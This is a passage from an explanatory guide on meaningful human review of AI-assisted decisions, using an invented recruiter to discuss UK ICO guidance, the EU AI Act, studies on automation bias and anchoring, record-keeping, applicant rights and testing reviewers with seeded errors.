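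The panel should refuse even this if there is evidence that the tool treats some applicants worse than others. If six of the 12 errors were among 50 applicants with career gaps and six among the other 150, the error rates would be 12% and 4%. Chance could explain a difference based on so few errors, but the panel should ask for a larger trial before approving anything. It should also refuse if the supplier won't say when it changes the model, or if Marsh has too little time to read the applications first.

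### How exceptions go wrong

An exception can become routine if the panel approves notes for one round of hiring, renews the permission for the next because nobody complained, and has stopped asking for evidence by the fourth. Rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about notes they have never seen, so the lack of complaints doesn't show that the tool works. Each renewal should depend on the errors Marsh logged and a fresh sample checked by someone else. If the tool keeps passing, the employer should openly change its list instead of renewing the exception indefinitely.

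The ICO allows fast-track approval of a low-risk use if it has already assessed a similar one and shown its benefits. This avoids repeating assessments, but "similar" can be interpreted too broadly. Approval to use AI for notes on job applications might be used to justify using it for notes on grievances, where a missing sentence could hide an allegation of harassment. An employer should keep sensitive areas out of any fast track.

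Emergencies need a separate approval process, though a large backlog of applications is seldom an emergency. Digital Government Hub's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, a template for American public agencies, lets a department director approve urgent use in writing before it starts. The department must then send the case to the chief AI officer for review, within a suggested 30 days. That is a long time if the tool is making mistakes about people. The template also treats any undocumented breach of the policy as a security incident, which makes it harder for staff to claim an exception afterwards.

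Another common failure is letting the team that benefits from an exception approve it. The recruitment systems manager wants the tool to succeed, and the HR director would like hiring to cost less, so either could honestly judge a 6% error rate good enough. The panel can guard against this by setting its limit before the trial. If it had required the top of the 95% interval for the error rate to be below 5%, the tool would have passed only with three or fewer errors in 200.

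People outside recruitment may not know which mistakes matter, so the panel should hear from Marsh and the manager. To keep the decision independent, other people should vote, choose the sample and do the checking.

The hardest failure to notice is a supplier replacing the model behind a summary button without telling the employer. The trial's 6% then applies to a tool the employer no longer has. The new model may well be better on average, but it may also make different mistakes or treat one group worse. Both the college and the ICO require a new evaluation after a material change, but this only works if someone knows about the change.

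The employer can use its contract to require notice of changes to the model and, where the supplier allows it, can fix the model version. It should also regularly rerun some of the old applications. A rerun of 50 would reveal a collapse in quality but could easily miss a doubling of the error rate, because that would mean about six errors instead of three. The employer should therefore repeat the full trial of 200 after any announced change, and Marsh should write her own notes until the panel has seen the result.

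## Reviewing a case before deciding it

With the panel's permission in place, Helen Marsh can start on the 1,000 applications. Her employer had guessed that each would take five minutes. It now times three experienced readers, who need an average of six minutes to read an application, reach a view and write down why. Marsh follows the same procedure for each one:

1. Read the application itself.
2. Form a provisional view and note it in a line.
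3. Look at any AI output that the employer permits.
4. Where the output conflicts with her view, go back to the source.
5. Decide.
6. Write the reasons in her own words.

Janet Pryce, an invented applicant, is an electrician. Marsh reads her CV and notes: "Invite. Nine years of commercial wiring. Two-year gap, probably irrelevant." She opens the software's output only after writing this note. The licence check is marked "not confirmed", and the draft note lists four years of experience. Marsh returns to the CV and sees that the draft counted only the most recent job. She phones Pryce, who explains that she registered under her previous surname, and Marsh confirms this in the register. Marsh invites Pryce to interview and records the nine years of experience and how she confirmed the licence.

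Reading takes about four and a half of the six minutes, or 75 hours for all the applications. It is the only dependable way to find what a summary leaves out, but most of those hours go on people who won't get a job. Marsh will also tire as she reads. If she reads in order of arrival, she will always reach the late applicants when she is most tired, so she should shuffle the pile first.

A reviewer who notes a provisional view before reading the AI's output has something to compare it with. This takes half a minute per case, or just over eight hours in total. But people defend what they have written down, so she may dismiss a correction she ought to accept. Adding what would change her mind, such as "unless the licence has lapsed", makes it easier for her to back down.

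The AI output can show Marsh what she has missed. Without the licence check, she might have invited someone who wasn't allowed to do the work. But AI output takes time to read and may influence her even when it is wrong, so she should skip any output that couldn't give her new information.

When Marsh and the software disagree, she should go back to the source rather than split the difference, which would wrongly credit Pryce with six and a half years of experience. Checking a date is quick, and a phone call takes perhaps ten minutes. But Marsh looks again only where she and the software differ, so if both have misread the same line, she will probably never find out.

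Marsh can decide each case separately in seconds. If she instead selects 50 applicants and clicks "reject all", she may lose the benefit of her earlier care.

Writing down reasons takes about a minute per case, or nearly 17 hours in total. Someone who can't explain a rejection in two sentences may not have a good reason for it. But people also invent respectable reasons for choices they made on instinct, so a written reason doesn't prove why the reviewer made the decision. AI could write the reasons faster, but the reviewer might then sign a conclusion she had never reached.

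### What UK and EU law ask of a reviewer

The procedure fits closely with the UK regulator's criteria for meaningful human involvement. According to the ICO's draft guidance, the person involved should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
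- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list isn't exhaustive. The reviewer should apply it every time she makes a decision about a person, since spot checks are not enough, and she has to do so before the decision takes effect, while she can still change it. Slaughter and May, a law firm, notes that the draft emphasizes the reviewer's own capacity more than earlier guidance did.

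In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late. An HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, which the ICO accepts as meaningful involvement. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which reports its findings from employers, describes a recruiting manager whose involvement is not always meaningful. Software marks candidates red, amber or green. He has been trained to review every score, but he concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions even though he clicked the button, so the same manager can be meaningfully involved in some decisions and not in others.

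The criteria include no minimum review time and no standard for how closely the reviewer must look at the data. The ICO's forthcoming statutory code may be more specific, but it probably won't take effect before 2027. Once it does, courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act approaches oversight through the design of the system. Suppliers of high-risk systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

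- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

The overseer does not have to decide each case, so an employer could meet these requirements without satisfying the ICO's criteria. But the ICO can only tell an employer to train its reviewers, whereas Article 14 obliges the supplier to give them a system they can understand and stop. An employer buying software in Britain could ask for the same features in its contract.

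### Seeing the AI's answer first or last

Marsh notes her view before she sees any AI output because the output might otherwise anchor her. Recent experiments support this only in part.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans for their opinions of four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Some participants saw an AI summary of customer reviews before seeing some of the reviews, and others saw it afterwards. The summaries had more influence on people who saw them first. The reviews had about the same influence whether people saw them first or second, and only the reviews could displace an impression participants had already formed. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them.

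Choosing a dog leash for a friend is very different from choosing an employee, but the result favours reading the source first. It also suggests that a reviewer who has already seen a summary can undo some of its effect by reading the source.

In one randomised trial, doctors did at least as well when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, published in 2026, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors written descriptions of patients to diagnose. One group saw the answer from a customised version of GPT-4 first, and the other group answered first. Both then saw a comparison of the two sets of answers. The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%, against 75% for doctors using only conventional resources. The 3-point gap between the two orders wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was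 designed to detect a gap of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group did 8.9% better, and that difference was significant.

The AI alone averaged 87%, so the answer a doctor anchored on was usually a good one. Forming a view first protects a reviewer from a poor tool but may reduce how much a good tool helps her. After seeing the AI, doctors who had answered first improved their diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. A diagnosis also has an answer that others can check, which hiring decisions usually lack. Where a rule requires a person to decide, putting her view first also shows that she had one, whether or not it makes the decision more accurate.

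In the trial, the doctor's answers also anchored the AI's. In a sample of cases where the AI saw the doctor's three diagnoses before giving its own, supposedly independent list, that list included all three 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The trial used GPT-4, which is now an old model, and newer ones may do this less. But Marsh can avoid the problem simply by never showing the software her provisional view.

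Reviewers rely more on an AI tool when they are hurried. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI estimates. The AI improved their work overall, but experts abandoned an initially correct estimate because of wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. It also gave the AI's estimate more weight in the final answer, though still slightly less than the expert's own. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

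### Forced pauses and explanations

Cognitive forcing functions are software features that make people think before they can accept the software's advice. The best-known test of them is now more than five years old and used a simulated AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. The AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time.

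Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or answer first and then revise. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient, and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
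| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

With the pauses, people made fewer of the mistakes caused by bad AI advice, but people without AI still did far better on those questions. Across all the questions, the pauses made no significant difference, presumably because people also rejected some good advice. Answering first worked no better than waiting or clicking, so this study doesn't show that Marsh's second step is better than a simple delay. An employer has more reason to force a pause if it worries about wrongly rejecting someone on bad advice than if it cares most about average accuracy, which would improve little.

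Pauses also annoy people. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, a 2026 study of AI-assisted writing, cites earlier research in which the designs that best reduced overreliance were often the most frustrating. A recruiter who has to wait 30 seconds on each of 1,000 applications loses more than eight hours, and she may not spend that time thinking about the applications. Writing a provisional view for 30 seconds takes just as long but gives her something useful.

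Explanations don't reliably stop people from following wrong advice, though suppliers often present them as the remedy. In the 2021 study, everyone who received advice also received an explanation of it, and those who saw both immediately were right only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critical review, argues that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. It cites a neuroradiology study in which fluent explanations from GPT-4 led readers to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong. The effect isn't universal. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), visual explanations made a system seem more reliable, but there was no evidence that people trusted it more.

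Explanations are more useful when the reader can check them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with an AI partner and found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. "Limited relevant experience" gives Marsh nothing to check, whereas "Four years of experience, from the job starting in 2022" points her to a line of the CV, where she would see the earlier jobs above or below it.

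### A second reader

Remote biometric identification picks someone out at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a station with a database of photographs. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match may lead to someone's arrest or detention.

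It matters that the second reader works separately, because a reader who sees the first reader's conclusion has to resist its influence as well as the AI's. The two-person crews in Skitka's flight simulations missed as many of the aid's failures as people working alone, but they worked side by side with the same aid.

Breast cancer screening provides better evidence on when a second reader is worth having. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each scan. Sweden's MASAI trial (Hernström and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this arrangement or to one in which AI first scored each scan for risk. The highest-risk scans still went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one, who could also see the AI's output. Radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. A good tool can thus direct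 second readers to the cases that most need them. However, a biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right to be suspicious, and recruiters have no equivalent test.

If Colin Reeve, Marsh's deputy, reread all the applications, he would need another 100 hours. The employer could instead have Marsh mark the 100 rejections she found hardest and have Reeve read those without seeing her view, which would take 10 hours. If they disagree, they discuss it and Marsh decides, so the applicant still has one person to ask for an explanation. Reeve would not catch applications that Marsh wrongly thought were easy to reject, so he should also read a few of the rejections she found easy.

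### When accepting takes less work than rejecting

Software can also influence a decision by making one answer easier to give. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies rules to immigration records and recommends what staff should consider next. Booth reported in The Guardian's *AI tool could influence Home Office immigration decisions, critics say* (2024) that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but only had to click a button and confirm an update to other systems to accept one.

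Suppose a caseworker sees 60 recommendations a day, doubts 15 of them, and has to spend two minutes explaining each one she rejects. Rejecting all 15 would take her half an hour, while accepting them would take almost no time. That gives her a reason to accept recommendations she doubts, even if nobody tells her to.

The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), issued in a freedom of information dispute, records the Home Office's account of how staff use IPIC. The Home Office says that IPIC only recommends which cases to prioritise so that they move towards a conclusion, and doesn't recommend whether to grant an application or bail. It says that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant, and that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It adds that accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, because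 staff must still enter it in another system.

The Information Commissioner accepted this account when deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of some documents, but he was not judging how well its staff reviewed cases. In August 2025 the campaign group Privacy International complained to him about IPIC and a second tool, which recommends whether migrants should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that "design nudges" encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some of the resulting decisions may be solely automated. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the Home Office used the tagging tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023. The ICO does not appear to have announced the outcome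 of its investigation.

Explanations of rejections are useful because they show developers where the rules go wrong. The Home Office could keep that benefit without making acceptance easier than rejection by asking for a short reason either way. That would slow down the easy cases, and staff might paste in the same sentence each time. It would add nothing for Marsh, who already writes a reason for every decision. Her employer only has to make sure that the software never preselects an answer and that inviting someone takes as many clicks as rejecting them.

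### When there isn't enough time

All of this depends on how many hours reviewers have. The table shows how long one person would need to read 1,000 applications at five hours a day, and how many readers it would take to finish them in a five-day week.

| Time per application | Total hours | Working days for one reader | Readers needed to finish in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes | 100 | 20 | 4 |
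| Three minutes | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| One minute | Under 17 | Under 4 | 1 |

If the HR director tells Marsh to finish alone in four days, she has 20 hours, or 72 seconds per application. Just reading an application takes four and a half minutes. She could read about 200 properly and reject the rest unread, or glance at them all. Either way, the deadline makes a real review of every case impossible, even if the procedure requires one.

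Some cases need less than six minutes. If 400 applicants lack a qualification that the advertisement required, Marsh can confirm this in a minute each, including a check for an overseas equivalent. Those 400 take just under seven hours and the other 600 take 60, which reduces the total from 100 hours to about 67. That is still more than three times the work that fits into four days.

The director can postpone the interviews or share out the work. If four people read 250 applications each, one may be stricter than another. They could all read the same 20 applications first and compare their views, which would add about six hours of reading. The director could also replace CVs with a short form that asks only about the job's requirements. The form would be quicker to read but would give unusual candidates less room to explain themselves.

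She could even draw 300 applications at random and have Marsh read only those, which would take 30 hours. A random draw favours neither people who apply early nor people whom the software rates highly. But it would probably exclude about 70% of the best applicants, along with 70% of the others. Nobody would consider the 700 applications left out, so the employer couldn't claim that a person had decided those cases. It should announce the draw in the advertisement.

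The remaining choice, described earlier, is to let software reject people and apply the legal safeguards. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. An employer can't keep the 72-second reviews and still describe the result as Marsh's decision.

Saving time with AI doesn't guarantee more time for review. When the Home Office announced that it would use AI in asylum work, it said this could save decision-makers up to an hour per case, EIN reported. If managers fill the saved time with more cases, officials will have no extra time to check the AI's work.

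### Does human review make bad tools respectable?

The American scholar Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies from around the world, which generally assume that a person can catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green reviewed the research and concluded that people mostly can't do this reliably. If he is right, a policy that permits a risky tool on condition that someone oversees it doesn't provide the intended protection. The public is reassured to see a human in charge, the agency and its supplier can blame that person when something goes wrong, and nobody asks whether the agency should have used the tool at all.

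Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that its planned oversight works in practice. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification and approve or reject it. He doesn't propose leaving the algorithm in charge without a human.

One reply is that people in these systems do more than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price list other roles, such as giving reasons, treating the person affected with dignity, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. Someone who catches few errors may still do some of these well. But the scholars also warn that lawmakers often add a human without deciding what that person should do. And a reviewer who spends 72 seconds on a case is poorly placed to fill any of these roles.

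The evidence on catching errors is also more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a score when it was mistaken, and making people pause helped them catch some of the AI's errors. These partial successes depended on what reviewers could see and how much time they had. They support Green's demand for evidence about each arrangement more than a general faith in oversight.

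A third reply is that an organisation that no longer has to provide human review may simply automate its decisions, as British law now often allows. Green would answer that whoever wants the tool should bear the burden of proof. This works for a public agency that must seek approval, but is harder to impose on a private employer, which can buy ranking software without asking anyone.

The invented employer's panel did some of what Green wants by demanding a trial and refusing the summaries. But it relied on Marsh to correct the draft notes without evidence that she would notice their mistakes. The trial measured the tool's error rate, but nobody has yet measured how often Marsh catches the errors.

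## Keeping records, answering challenges and checking that people really decide

To measure how often Helen Marsh catches the software's mistakes, her employer needs to know what she saw and did in each case. An applicant who asks why he was rejected needs much the same information. Marsh has to record it at the time, because a month later she won't remember one application among 1,000.

### What the record must hold

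The ICO's draft guidance emphasises clear records of how and when people took part in a decision, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. For an assisted decision, the record should contain:

- who decided, and when;
- what the AI produced, word for word;
- which product, model version and settings produced it;
- what else the decision-maker read, and whom she spoke to;
- whether she departed from the output, and how;
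- her reasons, in her own words.

The employer has to store the output itself because running the software again may produce something different, as Privacy International's test showed. If someone later finds a fault, the employer can use the version number to identify the other cases that need checking.

An entry of "AI output: none" is also useful. A record of any AI output for each application would have settled whether Workday's AI features scored the people who joined the age claim.

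When software recommends a decision, a reader can easily see whether the person departed from it. Marsh's software only drafts notes, so there is no recommendation to compare her decision with. She instead records whether she changed anything in the draft that could have affected the outcome, which excludes edits such as fixing a comma.

Daniel Frost, a fictional electrician, was one of about 100 applicants whom Marsh marked for comparison. She invited 30 people to interview, but not him. His record looks like this.

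| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Not invited to interview, 14 May |
| Decided by | Helen Marsh |
| View before seeing any AI output | "Good candidate, but mostly domestic work. Compare." |
| AI output | Licence check: "confirmed". Draft note: "Six years of commercial wiring" (full text attached) |
| Version | The product, model version and settings that the panel authorised |
| Also read | The full CV and application form |
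| Departure from output | Yes. The CV shows two years of commercial wiring and four of domestic |
| Reasons | "The job is commercial wiring. Everyone I invited has done at least four years of it, and Mr Frost has done two." |

Software can fill in the date, version and output, and Marsh writes the rest. She already writes a provisional view and her reasons, so keeping the record adds little to her six minutes.

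A complete record can still be false, because a recruiter can record that she read a full CV she never opened, or paste in reasons that a chatbot wrote. The employer needs evidence that she doesn't supply herself, such as a time stamp showing that she saved her own initial assessment before the AI's draft appeared. The employer should also delete the records once they could no longer be needed for a complaint or legal claim, since they contain a lot of information about people it never hired.

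### Telling the applicant and reviewing the case again

Frost should hear about the AI twice. The job advertisement can explain that software checks licences and drafts some of the recruiter's notes, and that a recruiter reads every application and decides. The rejection email can then deal with his own case:

> Helen Marsh read your application and decided not to invite you to interview. Everyone she invited had at least four years of commercial wiring experience, and your CV shows two. Software confirmed your licence and drafted a note on your application, and she corrected the note. If we have a fact wrong, or you would like another recruiter to consider your application, please reply by 21 May.

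The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* advises employers that make automated decisions to tell candidates how they use the tool, how accurate it is and what safeguards exist. The information doesn't have to be complicated or help anyone game the system. Marsh's employer could add that 6% of the summaries in its trial contained a mistake that might have mattered. That might alarm some applicants, but it would give them a reason to check the facts in the email.

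If Frost replies that he has done five years of commercial wiring but left three of them off his CV, Marsh should add this to the record and decide again. If the employer recorded Frost's experience wrongly, data protection law lets Frost have it corrected. Correcting the record doesn't by itself change the decision, so the employer's own rule should require Marsh to reconsider.

If he asks for a fresh review, it goes to Colin Reeve, who has not dealt with the application. European regulators' guidelines, quoted in earlier ICO guidance, require the reviewer of an automated decision to assess the case thoroughly and to have the authority and capability to change the decision. The employer applies the same standard here. Reeve reads the application and forms a view before he opens Marsh's reasons, because Marsh's conclusion could anchor him just as a score could. He doesn't use the draft note.

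The review has to happen while it can still help, so the employer could keep three interview slots free until the deadline for replies has passed. If a tenth of the 970 rejected applicants asked for a review, Reeve would need just under 10 hours. Confident people are probably more likely to ask, which gives them a second chance that equally good but less confident applicants don't get. The employer can reduce this unfairness by offering a review in every rejection email and asking for only a one-line reply.

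### Which rights cover assisted decisions

Marsh's employer offers Frost a review under its own rule. UK law would not have given him one, because a person made the decision. The main legal rights are as follows.

| Right | Person decides with AI's help | Solely automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| To be told how an organisation uses personal data, get a copy and correct errors (EU and UK GDPR) | Yes | Yes |
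| To meaningful information about the logic of the decision (EU and UK GDPR) | Generally no, but in the EU a score can itself count as the decision | Yes, if significant |
| To give one's own view, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome (EU and UK GDPR) | No | Generally yes, if significant |
| To an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision (EU AI Act, Article 86) | Yes, for most high-risk uses, if the decision is significant | Yes, unless other EU law already gives the same right |

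In Britain, an organisation that makes significant automated decisions must give people information when it collects their data, when they ask for a copy of it and when it makes the decision. The ICO warns that information that satisfies one of these duties may not satisfy another. Frost, for example, can't learn from a general privacy notice why he in particular was unsuccessful.

The EU's highest court has ruled on how much an organisation must explain about an automated assessment. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. She asked how it had reached that result. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, or at least by not explaining why it couldn't. A second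 court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the EU court what Dun & Bradstreet had to do.

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that automates credit assessments must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because she couldn't understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may help. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

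Suppose an employer in the EU lawfully lets software reject applicants who score below 60. Telling an applicant only "You scored 48" would not meet this standard. An applicant who is told "The software counted two years of commercial wiring, and four would have raised your score to 61" knows what to dispute. Such comparisons can also expose discrimination, for example if changing only the date of birth raises the score. They work less well for a ranking, because the experience an applicant needed depends on who else applied.

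The duty applies to automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Because of the SCHUFA ruling, it also covers some cases in which a person formally decides. It would not normally cover a decision like Marsh's.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a person's right to ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation when it has based a decision on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment but excluding critical infrastructure. Other EU or national law may restrict it.

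The phrase "on the basis of" leaves open how much the AI must have contributed. The recital that explains Article 86 refers to decisions based mainly on the AI's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by an Austrian ministry, favour a broader reading, in which the right covers any use of AI that could by its nature significantly influence the result. They argue that the legislators must have meant to add something to Article 22 of the GDPR, which on a common view didn't apply once a person had properly examined the case, even if automation bias had affected her. Wendehorst's own proposals helped bring about Article 86. A court may prefer the recital's narrower wording.

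Wendehorst and Dorffner also think an employer using a high-risk system can't escape the duty by claiming it used the system only for a minor task. But the right doesn't arise if the supplier has validly classed the system as not high-risk.

Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this year's amendments postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for Annex III systems, until 2 December 2027. But those sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). An employer could therefore argue that no recruitment tool is legally high-risk yet, so nobody can use the Article 86 right before December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86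 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators who wanted to postpone the right would have done so. The text supports either argument, but an employer that prepares its explanations now doesn't need to know which is correct.

A second gap could last longer, because the Act exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that selling one unit of a model before then also exempts later units of the same design. The exemption's wording covers the whole Act, so it may remove the right to an explanation along with the technical requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

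### What the UK regulator found at employers

Rights that depend on whether a person made the decision are of little use if the organisation wrongly believes that one did. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026), based on the evidence from over 30 employers mentioned earlier, concludes that many are likely to be making solely automated decisions, often without realising it.

Employers generally required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores on a dashboard and choose by hand who went through, and they regarded this as meaningful human involvement. But they couldn't consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers.

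Because these employers believed that people were deciding, they hadn't put the legal safeguards in place. In one of the ICO's case studies, an employer tells candidates in its privacy policy only that screening "may be automated". In another, an employer uses a chatbot to interview candidates and reject some of them. It tells candidates by email that they can ask for human intervention, but it has no process for handling the requests. The ICO criticised some employers for sending candidates to the software supplier's privacy notice instead of their own, because the employer is accountable for the decision.

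The findings are less clear about what candidates could do in practice. One chapter mentions only two employers that offered human review of a decision, as a general way to settle disputes, while the ICO's *Key findings* refers to "many" with standard procedures for contesting decisions and providing human intervention. Perhaps many had written procedures and few could show them working, but the ICO doesn't explain the difference.

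The ICO looked at employers' processes but did not audit them or examine what happened to candidates, so it didn't establish how many people were wrongly rejected. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may also be more careful than others. DIGIT reported that the regulator wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions, and that all of them promised to act on its recommendations.

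The research also casts doubt on what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output and only 2% reported no oversight. It also cites a 2024 survey in which 1% of UK businesses said they used automated decision-making, and infers that the true figure is low because many systems keep a person involved. But the ICO found that many of the employers it spoke to wrongly believed this about their own systems.

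### What ordinary figures can reveal

An organisation can use its records to check whether its managers review cases properly, which is better than asking them. The records already contain most of what it needs for a first check.

The agreement rate is the share of decisions that match the AI's output, and the override rate is the share that differ. Neither rate alone shows how well reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose two organisations each decide 1,000 cases and override the AI in 20 of them, a rate of 2%. In the first, the AI was wrong 20 times and the reviewers caught every mistake. In the second, it was wrong 200 times and they caught only a tenth of the mistakes.

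Two European examples show why low override rates arouse suspicion. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Poland abandoned the system in 2019. In Catalonia, prison staff have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending, among other things. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff changed its result in about 3% of cases. Both figures are historical, and neither measures how often the software was right. The case against the Polish system rests more on critics' explanations for the low rate, which included clerks' lack of time and fear of their superiors.

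The ICO previously advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and also can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report. It added that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the AI.

An organisation can hide the tool's output in a random sample of cases, as the Dane County bail trial did, and compare how often reviewers agree with the tool when they see its output and when they don't. If reviewers agreed 70% of the time without seeing the output and 98% of the time after seeing it, the tool would be changing many of their decisions. The organisation would still have to find out whether those changes made the decisions better.

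Time per case can show that a review was too quick to be real. Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds is plainly too short. An average of six minutes can still include many rushed reviews, for example if 500 applications took 11 minutes each and 500 took one. The employer should therefore count the cases that took less time than it takes to read a file. Longer times don't prove that a real review took place, because a recruiter may have left the application open while doing something else.

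Differences between reviewers' decisions are informative if the employer assigns cases at random. If Reeve invites three times as many people as Marsh from similar piles, both can read the same 20 applications and discuss where they differ. Similar rates don't show that reviewers are equally good, because good and bad reviewers may override a tool equally often, as the bail judges did.

Appeals reveal particular mistakes but not how common mistakes are. Suppose 40 of the 970 rejected applicants ask for a review and Reeve reverses eight of those decisions, or 20%. The other 930 rejections are probably sounder, since people with a good case have more reason to ask. A lack of appeals is just as hard to interpret. Employers told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely queried or contested decisions, but the ICO had no evidence to explain why. Reeve should therefore also reread perhaps 50 randomly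 chosen rejections that nobody challenged.

Reading single cases won't uncover a bias that appears only in the totals. The ICO expects employers that use automated decision-making in recruitment to test regularly and review outcomes for bias every month, according to Mondaq (2026). Few of the employers it spoke to reviewed outcomes regularly. An employer needs to know people's ethnicity to compare outcomes by ethnic group, but Marsh's employer keeps that information out of its AI tools. It can hold the information in a separate file that neither Marsh nor the software can open. In the EU, this year's amendments to the AI Act let organisations process such data where strictly necessary to detect bias, subject to safeguards.

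### Planting errors to see who notices

The most direct test is to give reviewers "seeded cases", in which the AI output is deliberately wrong, and count how often they correct it. The employer should build these cases from old applications with the names changed, so that a missed error can't harm anyone. Staff should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests.

The invented employer prepares 250 draft notes. It checks that 200 are accurate and plants one material error in each of the other 50. In 25 of these it alters a fact, such as the number of years in a job, and in the other 25 it leaves out something important, such as a qualification. Marsh and Reeve each get half the notes, together with the original applications, mixed in with other work.

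They catch 30 of the 50 errors, or 60%. A different set of errors would probably give a somewhat different figure, and the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 72%. Even at 72%, they would miss more than a quarter of the errors.

The panel expected about six of the 100 notes in a round of hiring to be wrong. If that is right and Marsh catches 60% of the errors, she will correct three or four notes and rely on the other two or three that are wrong. She could catch a smaller share in real hiring than in the test, where a fifth of the notes contained errors, because people tend to keep looking for mistakes when they keep finding them.

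The employer also needs to check whether Marsh and Reeve changed correct facts in the 200 accurate notes. In this test they did so in only four. If they had done so in 40, they would have done more harm than good.

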